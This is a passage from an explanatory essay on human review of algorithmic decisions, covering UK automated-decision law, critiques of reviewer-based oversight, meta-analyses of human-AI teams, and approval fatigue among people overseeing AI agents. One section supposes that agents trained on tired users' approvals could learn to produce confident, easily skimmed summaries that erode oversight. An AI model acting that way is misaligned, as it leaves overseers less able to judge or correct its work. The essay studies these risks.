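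Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. If a machine alone refuses someone a loan, the applicant can use Article 22C to contest the refusal. The applicant loses that right if a loan officer reviews the same recommendation and agrees with it, even if the officer agreed only because of automation bias. Other law may still help, such as the Tameside duty, which Huq discusses. This rule of English public law requires officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding.

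### What makes involvement meaningful

The applicant's rights therefore depend on the word "meaningful", which the UK legislation does not define. The legislation requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, and lets a minister make further rules. European guidelines, cited in LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), call for human review to be more than a "token gesture".

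The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is more specific. The reviewer should understand the system, consider the data behind the decision and have the authority to change the outcome. She must review every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. In one example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

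These criteria test whether a person can influence decisions, but not whether she improves them. The mid-Atlantic bail judges would probably have met the criteria, yet most did worse than the algorithm.

A high override rate is not a good test of human review either. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A reviewer who corrects 80% of its errors and spoils 1% of its right answers overrides about 5% of its recommendations and raises accuracy to 98%. A reviewer who overrides 10% at random seems more independent but lowers accuracy to 86%.

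In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required the score to come with a list of warnings and barred judges from letting it determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score cannot improve sentences if it never changes them. But the court's finding concerned only one sentence, and a score can change the result in a close case without being the sole reason for it. It is harder to know what a judge would have decided without the score. Judges may not know this themselves, and few analysts in the farm trial mentioned their agent when they explained their choices.

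### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts about government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required meaningful involvement. Green argues that these texts rely on people to judge when to override an algorithm, which most experiments find people do badly.

According to Green, this assumption does two kinds of harm. It legitimises flawed systems, because officials who would not trust an algorithm alone feel safe adopting it with a reviewer. It also moves blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.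 At that rate there are 24 wrong matches for every right one, so even if officers accepted every right match, they would have to reject 23 of every 24 wrong ones for half of the accepted matches to be correct.

The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system that made their task so difficult. Green's argument about blame is therefore convincing even if some reviewers are skilled. The claim about ability needs more qualification now than when Green made it, because the better bail judges seem to have used contextual information well, and Swedish radiologists detected more cancers with AI than without it.

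Green also goes too far in saying that policymakers should improve or stop using an algorithm they do not trust to run without many overrides. An algorithm that is unacceptable alone may still be useful if reviewers correct enough of its errors and would do worse without it. An agency would need evidence that this is true of its own reviewers.

### Making the institution prove that review works

Green would instead require that evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, no matter how accurate the system or its reviewers are. For other uses, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. Green would rely mainly on the algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and on people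 alone when it is untrustworthy and the decision needs much discretion. In mixed cases, people would decide unaided unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

The agency would also have to test how people use the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring how practitioners use it after adoption. It would publish its justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology in this way.

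A useful test need not be very large. Suppose an agency gives its reviewers 400 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones, and the reviewers wrongly change 5% of the right ones and correct half of the wrong ones. If the machine will be right 95% of the time in use, review would lower accuracy by an estimated 2.25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that loss is about 0.2 to 4.3 points, treating the cases as independent. The agency would have good reason to doubt that its reviewers improve accuracy, although planted errors may change how alert they are.

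The test needs cases with known answers, which are hard to find for bail or child welfare. Putting the burden of proof on the algorithm also favours unaided officials, who have often done worse than simple formulas and rarely have to prove their own accuracy. Green replies that agencies can pursue reforms other than adopting an algorithm. Still, the comparison would be fairer if agencies applied the same standard of evidence to their existing decisions.

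### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Supporters of human review can accept all this evidence and still want a reviewer, because a government or company owes the people it judges more than accuracy. A defendant facing jail can reasonably expect somebody to consider the case, give reasons and be open to persuasion, and a more accurate score does not meet that expectation. Green also accepts that ethical and contextual decisions need human judgement.

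This is a good argument for having a person review every case that involves weighing conflicting aims, such as a mother's risk of misconduct against her children's need for her. The reviewer must have the time and power to depart from the machine's recommendation, or they will only be there to take the blame. The argument is weaker for fixed penalties for late tax returns, because the officials who chose the rule can answer for it and staff can explain individual results on request. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm, and finds that developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

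People also need a way to challenge a decision, but an appeal requires a reviewer only when somebody contests the result. In an invented example, a lender's machine refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong refusals she sees and spoils 5% of the right ones. If 40% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and 10% of the others, the results are:

| | Refusals reviewed | Wrong refusals reversed | Right refusals reversed | Net gain |
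|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every refusal | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| Appeals only | 130 | 20 | 4.5 | +15.5 |

Appeals improve accuracy more, with far less work, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. They might improve it further if applicants supply contextual information that the machine lacked. But 80 people remain wrongly refused, compared with 50 if somebody reviews every case. As Green points out, many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and a remedy may come after the harm. Appeals also miss mistakes in the applicant's favour, since people who wrongly receive a loan have no reason to contest it.

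Someone also has to notice if a system is designed to predict the wrong thing, as when a child-welfare score predicts removal from home but screeners have to judge an allegation. Frontline staff may spot the mismatch, so they need a way to report it. An audit of a sample of cases can also find it, and comparing many cases helps reveal patterns that no single case would show.

The power to stop a system requires someone who monitors its overall performance and has the authority to shut it down, but it likewise does not require a reviewer on every case. The exception is an action that nobody can undo, where a person has to be able to intervene before it happens.

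### Overseers worn down by AI agents

AI agents make such interventions difficult because they carry out long series of actions, some irreversible, such as deleting files. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that because of how these agents are designed, overseeing them weakens the abilities people need for oversight.

One account describes a user who has to pursue her own goal while checking whether each of an agent's steps is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. After many requests she stops paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. As the agent does more of the work, she also loses track of what is happening and gets less practice at the task, as Bainbridge warned.

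If developers train agents on users' approvals, the next agent may be harder to oversee. Suppose an alert user approves 95% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones. Her approval raises the odds that a plan is sound by a factor of 4.75. If a tired user approves 95% of both kinds, her approval gives no information about soundness, but training still rewards whatever she approves. If she tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, later agents may produce more of them.

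The evidence for approval fatigue and inattention is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues draw partly on users' own reports and on a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but writing an essay with AI is different from supervising an agent. Their proposed feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a potential risk and have not measured it.

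They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while a plan is under way. They argue that better explanations will not be enough either, because a tired user may not read them closely and a wrong explanation can mislead her.

Their remedies include breaks, rotating staff, regular practice without AI, and making sure that overseers do not benefit from approving the agent's work. They also suggest asking users to commit to a view before seeing the agent's, though this did not help the clinicians in the heart-sound trial.

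Another proposal is to measure overseers' attention directly by planting errors, which can help show whether a falling override rate reflects a better agent or a less careful overseer. Suppose an organisation plants ten errors a week and investigates whenever an overseer misses at least five. An overseer who normally catches 80% of them would trigger an investigation in about 3% of weeks, and one who catches only 40% would do so in about 83%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results to judge staff performance.

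They would also let agents take minor steps without approval, to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. This is compatible with the ICO's rejection of spot checks, because its draft rule applies only to significant decisions about people. A company could let an agent gather and sort the documents for a job application and still have a manager decide whether to reject the applicant.

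## Results across 106 experiments, and the conditions for a combination to win

The fields covered so far differ in their tasks, machines and reviewers, so no single study shows how often a person and a machine do better together. A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, so it can give an average and show what the successful combinations had in common. Vaccaro and colleagues published the best-known one in 2024.

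### How the experiments were chosen and compared

The researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to measure how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed the same task. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, which supplied 370 comparisons because many tested several conditions or measures. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

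The experiments scored people in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of participants' scores

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a combination that scores 4 points below the AI has a g of about −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

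One drawback of g is that it depends on the length of the test, because luck affects a participant's score more on a short test. If all participants are equally skilled and right about 70% of the time, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on a 20-question test but less than 5 on a 100-question test. A 4-point loss is therefore a g of about −0.4 on the first test and −0.9 on the second.

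| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two in each comparison | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but not better than whichever of the two did best alone (complementarity). The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published.

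The second row changes how an organisation should read the third. AI alone did better than people alone in 249 of the comparisons and worse in 121. An organisation that had to choose one policy for all these tasks without testing any of them would have done best on average by combining people and AI, although the advantage over AI alone could be due to chance. The combination did worse only than assigning each task to whichever of the two was better at it, which requires the organisation to know which one that is.

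### When the combination won

Complementarity depended strongly on who was better alone:

| Kind of comparison | Number | Together, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| Making a decision | 336 | −0.27 |
| Creating something | 34 | 0.19 |

The average of −0.23 therefore partly reflects which tasks researchers chose to study. If the first two figures stay the same and AI is better alone in a share p of comparisons, the average is roughly

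0.46(1 − p) − 0.54p = 0.46 − p

AI was better in 67% of the comparisons, and for that share this gives −0.21, close to the published figure. The result would be zero if the share were 46%, and −0.44 if it were 90%.

Creation tasks asked for an open-ended response, such as a text or an image. The average gain from combining people and AI on these tasks was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly better than the average loss on decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes both parts that need human insight and routine parts that AI can fill in. In most decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

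The fake hotel reviews and bird photographs from the opening section show what separates a winning combination from a losing one. The AI was equally accurate on both, but people alone did worse than it on the reviews and better on the birds. Suppose that the person's errors and the AI's were independent, and that participants always gave either their own answer or the AI's. What matters is then how often they picked the right one when only one was right:

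| Task | Only one of the two right | Right picks by always following whoever is better alone | Right picks by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 48% of cases | 69% | 60% |
| Birds | 36% of cases | 61% | 86% |

Participants would have done better to follow the AI every time on the reviews, but on the birds they evidently knew a good deal about which answer to trust in each case. This fits the researchers' suggestion that people who are skilled at a task are also better at judging advice about it. Some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on the type of case they were judging.

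Results varied widely around the averages. Among 315 comparisons that measured the accuracy of decisions, the combination beat both the person and the AI in 140, or 44%. An organisation therefore cannot infer from an average loss that its own combination will lose. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends randomised experiments comparing the person alone, the AI alone and the combination, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

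### Whether the baseline is fair

Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline makes the comparison slightly too hard for the combination. Suppose the person, the AI and the combination are all equally good. Luck will usually push either the person's or the AI's measured score above the other, and the higher one becomes the baseline. The baseline therefore tends to be too high.

The size of this tilt follows from the definition. With 50 participants in a group, the average score has a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations. If the AI's score is known exactly, the baseline will be too high by about 0.4 times that, or 0.06. If the AI's score is equally uncertain, the tilt rises to 0.08. It nearly disappears when either the group or the AI is clearly better, falling to about 0.001 with a true gap of 0.3 standard deviations. The tilt could therefore explain part of the average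 loss of 0.23, but not most of it unless the experiments were very small.

The referees for *Nature Human Behaviour*, the journal that published the study, had other objections. Their reports and the replies appear in the journal's *Peer Review Information*. The first version covered only 25 papers and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. One referee found the experiments unconvincing and another wanted the review to cover more years of research, so the researchers dropped the experiments and expanded the review.

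A third referee questioned whether average performance was the right measure. Hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about rare, serious errors, which barely affect an average. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, eight of them minor and two that each do 100 times as much harm as a minor one. A reviewer who catches those two but adds 10 minor errors lowers accuracy from 99.0% to 98.2%, yet cuts total harm from 208 to 18, counting each minor error as 1.

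Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by their consequences, but their pooled results still use the scores reported in the original experiments. The objection also does not show that reviewers catch the errors that matter, and inspectors tend to miss rare ones.

The results are easier to interpret when split by whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where the AI was better, the combination beat people alone by 0.73 but fell short of the AI alone by 0.53. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.39. People therefore gained more from AI help when the AI was better than they were, even though they wasted more of its advice in those cases.

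### Evidence from generative AI

The experiments end in June 2023, so few of them used language models like today's. Complementarity seemed to improve, from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those published in 2023, but the kinds of AI and task may have changed too. Combinations with simple statistical models averaged −0.59, compared with −0.02 for those with deep neural networks.

The trend does not continue in a newer synthesis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. All the papers were on generative AI, and almost none were in the earlier study. People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Removing outliers reduced that loss to 0.20, which was still statistically significant.

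Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, tested the AI alone, so the evidence about complementarity is much more limited than the full set of comparisons. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. The synthesis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it will tend to describe models older than the current ones.

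The synthesis began with a set of studies that included those from a 2026 review of clinicians working with language models. It also cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues on physicians' diagnostic reasoning, among studies with conflicting findings. A hospital should not treat the pooled averages as estimates for its own doctors, because they mix clinicians with students, office workers and people recruited online. People recruited through online task platforms gained less from AI than others did.

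Dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures. The 2024 study had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing patients in physical therapy | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts (quality out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

In the first, therapists gave the AI feedback on particular features of a patient's movement, and the AI then made the assessment. In the second, the AI passed on the images it predicted a person would classify better than it would. In the third, people edited summaries the AI had drafted, and the edited summaries were worse than those people wrote from scratch. So a division of labour can fail if it gives the first draft to the weaker partner. *AutoAnalysis* cannot show that dividing the work caused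 the gains, because the experiments that divided it also differed from the rest in other ways.

Some people improve on a model that is better than they are. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone answered 71% of questions correctly, above the human average, and people working with it did better than it did alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored 39% alone. Although the models' scores differed by 32 points, GPT-4o raised people's performance by only 8 points more than Llama did (24 percentage points versus 16). People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, which they could not have done by copying its answers. The study shows that people can add to a stronger model's performance. Both models are far behind current ones, however, so it does not show whether this will last as models improve.

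### Explanations need feedback

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a statistically significant difference to how combinations compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations fell short by 0.25 with explanations, which designers often hope will help people judge whether to accept advice, and by 0.21 without them. Showing the AI's confidence seemed to help a little, with a shortfall of 0.12 instead of 0.29. *AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (augmentation), but people can achieve such gains just by accepting more answers from a better machine.

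Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that explanations help only if people can learn which ones accompany good advice, and that the results were weak because most experiments gave them no chance to do so. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

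When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, human-machine combinations with explanations but no feedback averaged −0.31 relative to the better of the human or machine alone. Combinations with both explanations and feedback averaged 0.30, but the 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This idea is promising but has little direct evidence behind it. The positive figure rests on 24 comparisons, and no study in the set varied only the feedback. Tasks that allow immediate feedback may also be easier to learn. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to follow a better AI over time, but only where they had informative signals.

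Similarly, a confidence score is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) isolated this quality by comparing AIs that were each right 66% of the time. Each 0.1 increase in the AUC of an AI's confidence, the measure of separation used earlier, was associated with a gain of 2 percentage points over the better of person and AI, and multiplied the odds of complementarity by about 1.5. An organisation choosing between two equally accurate systems should therefore prefer the one whose confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

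### Why two predictions can beat both

If a patient will stay in hospital for 10 days, and a doctor predicts 8 while a program predicts 14, the average of 11 is closer than either because their errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel. Averaging two accuracy scores has no such benefit, because the result is always between them. The average of 81% and 73%, for example, is 77%. A reviewer who settles yes-or-no disagreements by tossing a coin gets this average accuracy. To do better than both the doctor and the program, she needs to know something about the individual case.

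For numerical predictions, the condition for a gain is simple. Let the person's errors have variance V₁, the machine's have variance V₂, and their covariance, which measures how far they err in the same direction, be C. Both are right on average. If the machine's prediction gets a weight w and the person's gets 1 − w, the mean squared error is

(1 − w)²V₁ + w²V₂ + 2w(1 − w)C

Some weighted average beats both predictions if and only if C is smaller than both V₁ and V₂. Dividing by the two standard deviations turns this into a limit on the correlation between their errors:

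correlation < smaller standard deviation / larger standard deviation

Suppose the person's errors have a standard deviation of 8 days and the machine's errors have a standard deviation of 4. Averaging in the person's estimate can improve on the machine's only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. If the errors are independent, the best weight on the machine is 0.8, which reduces the mean squared error from 16 for the machine alone to 12.8. Equal weights would raise it to 20. A combination can therefore do worse than the machine alone, even when the person's estimate adds useful information, because the weights are wrong.

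The weights can also vary with the kind of case. Donahue and colleagues, whose work Amin and colleagues summarise, show that complementarity is possible when each partner does better on some kinds of case. Suppose a person is wrong on 10% of one kind of scan and 30% of another, while a machine is wrong on 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second. If the two kinds are equally common, each partner is wrong on 20% of scans overall. A reviewer who knows only which kind each scan is, and follows the better partner for that kind four times out of five, is wrong on 14%.

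Amin and colleagues also cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that, except under restrictive conditions, no method can reliably beat both sets of predictions without information about how the two are related. This holds even when each set is known to be well calibrated.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) look for a similar limit when a rule chooses between two answers using each side's confidence. The general idea is sound, since two partners who always make the same mistakes cannot correct each other. But the proposed threshold for error correlation is hard to use. For two partners with the same accuracy a, the formula gives a²/(1 − a), which is above 1 whenever they are right more than 62% of the time. No correlation can exceed 1, so the formula then rules nothing out. Yet Guo, Wu and Yiu write that highly accurate partners need almost uncorrelated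 errors. The formula is only an approximation for partners close to guessing. The limit also does not apply to conversations that produce a new answer, as may have happened with GPT-4o.

### What happens as the machine improves

Amin and colleagues' model shows how the best arrangement changes as a machine gets better. As in the earlier example, each averages a set of clues, and the person ignores any overlap. Let λ be the share of the machine's clues that she already has, τ₀ the precision of what was known beforehand, τ_H the precision of her evidence and τ_A that of the machine's. The expected squared errors are

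person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

machine alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with machine: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first part of the last formula is the error she would have if the clues really were separate. The second part is the extra error caused by the overlap, both from the information the machine doesn't add and from counting clues twice.

If her evidence is as precise as what was known beforehand, the model gives these ranges for the machine's precision, as a multiple of hers:

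| Machine's clues she already has | She should decide alone | The two should decide together | The machine should decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | never | below 2.6 | above 2.6 |
| 67% | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.1 | above 1.1 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

With little overlap, even a weak machine helps her, because most of what it adds is new. With more overlap, a weak machine makes her decisions worse, and only a better one helps. With heavy overlap, which starts at 75% in this example, the two should never decide together.

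In all three rows, the machine eventually does better without her. In the first row, a machine three times as precise as she is has an expected squared error of 0.250 alone and 0.260 when she uses its advice. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would bring the error down to 0.245. She still knows something that the machine does not, but misusing its advice adds more error than her own clues remove. The researchers conclude that better AI favours automation unless people learn to use it better.

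The conclusion depends on how the machine improves. In the model, it collects more clues from a fixed pool, so the overlap stays roughly constant across generations. If the pool runs out before the machine reaches the threshold, the combination stays best. In the first row, that would happen if everything the machine could ever observe were worth only twice as much as her evidence. With no overlap, she would always improve on the machine. A new sensor or access to clinical notes could increase or reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues recommend training machines to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

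Even when a perfect reasoner would still improve on the machine, the improvement can be too small to justify paying for her time. In the example, she would reduce the machine's error by 2%. Under the model, accuracy is a reason to keep a person only if she has enough information of her own and uses the machine's advice well.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

When reviewers and the machine together do worse than the better of the two alone, an organisation needs to know what its reviewers are doing wrong. The 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues, described in the opening section, separates two losses, one from following the machine too often or too seldom and the other from following it in the wrong cases. It expresses each as a share of the largest possible gain from combining the two answers, compared with always following the better partner.

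In an invented example, a reviewer and a machine disagree on 100 yes-or-no judgments about images. The machine is right on 80% of the 50 clear images and 40% of the 50 blurred ones, so the reviewer is right on the other 60% of the blurred images. The best policy is to follow the machine on the clear images and the reviewer on the blurred ones.

| Policy | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the machine | 60 |
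| Best choice for each kind of image | 70 |
| Best choices that follow the machine 70 times | 66 |
| Reviewer follows the machine on 70% of each kind | 54 |

She follows the machine 70 times when she should follow it 50 times. This apparent over-reliance loses her only 4 right answers (70 − 66), while her failure to distinguish the two kinds of image loses her 12 (66 − 54). If the organisation taught her to trust the machine less, and she followed it on half of the images of each kind, her score would fall to 50, even though she would be following it exactly as often as the ideal reviewer.

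Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In the first, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a perfect reasoner would have gained little from the people's answers, so the experiment had almost no chance of finding complementarity. In the second, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Together they scored higher than either alone, but well below the best possible score. Nearly all of the loss came from people following the AI on the wrong questions. People also followed it too often, as the original researchers had suspected because explanations made people accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

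In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right level of reliance on the AI, but were slightly worse at distinguishing good advice from bad. Committing to an answer first may therefore change how often people accept advice without helping them recognise when it is wrong.

The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because the ideal reasoner in the main analysis effectively knows which answer to each case turned out to be right. Luck is therefore counted as a missed opportunity, as it was in the comparison with a perfect chooser in the October 2026 study of paid raters. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with cases grouped into broad types, so that the ideal reasoner could use only patterns that held up in other data, and reached the same conclusions.
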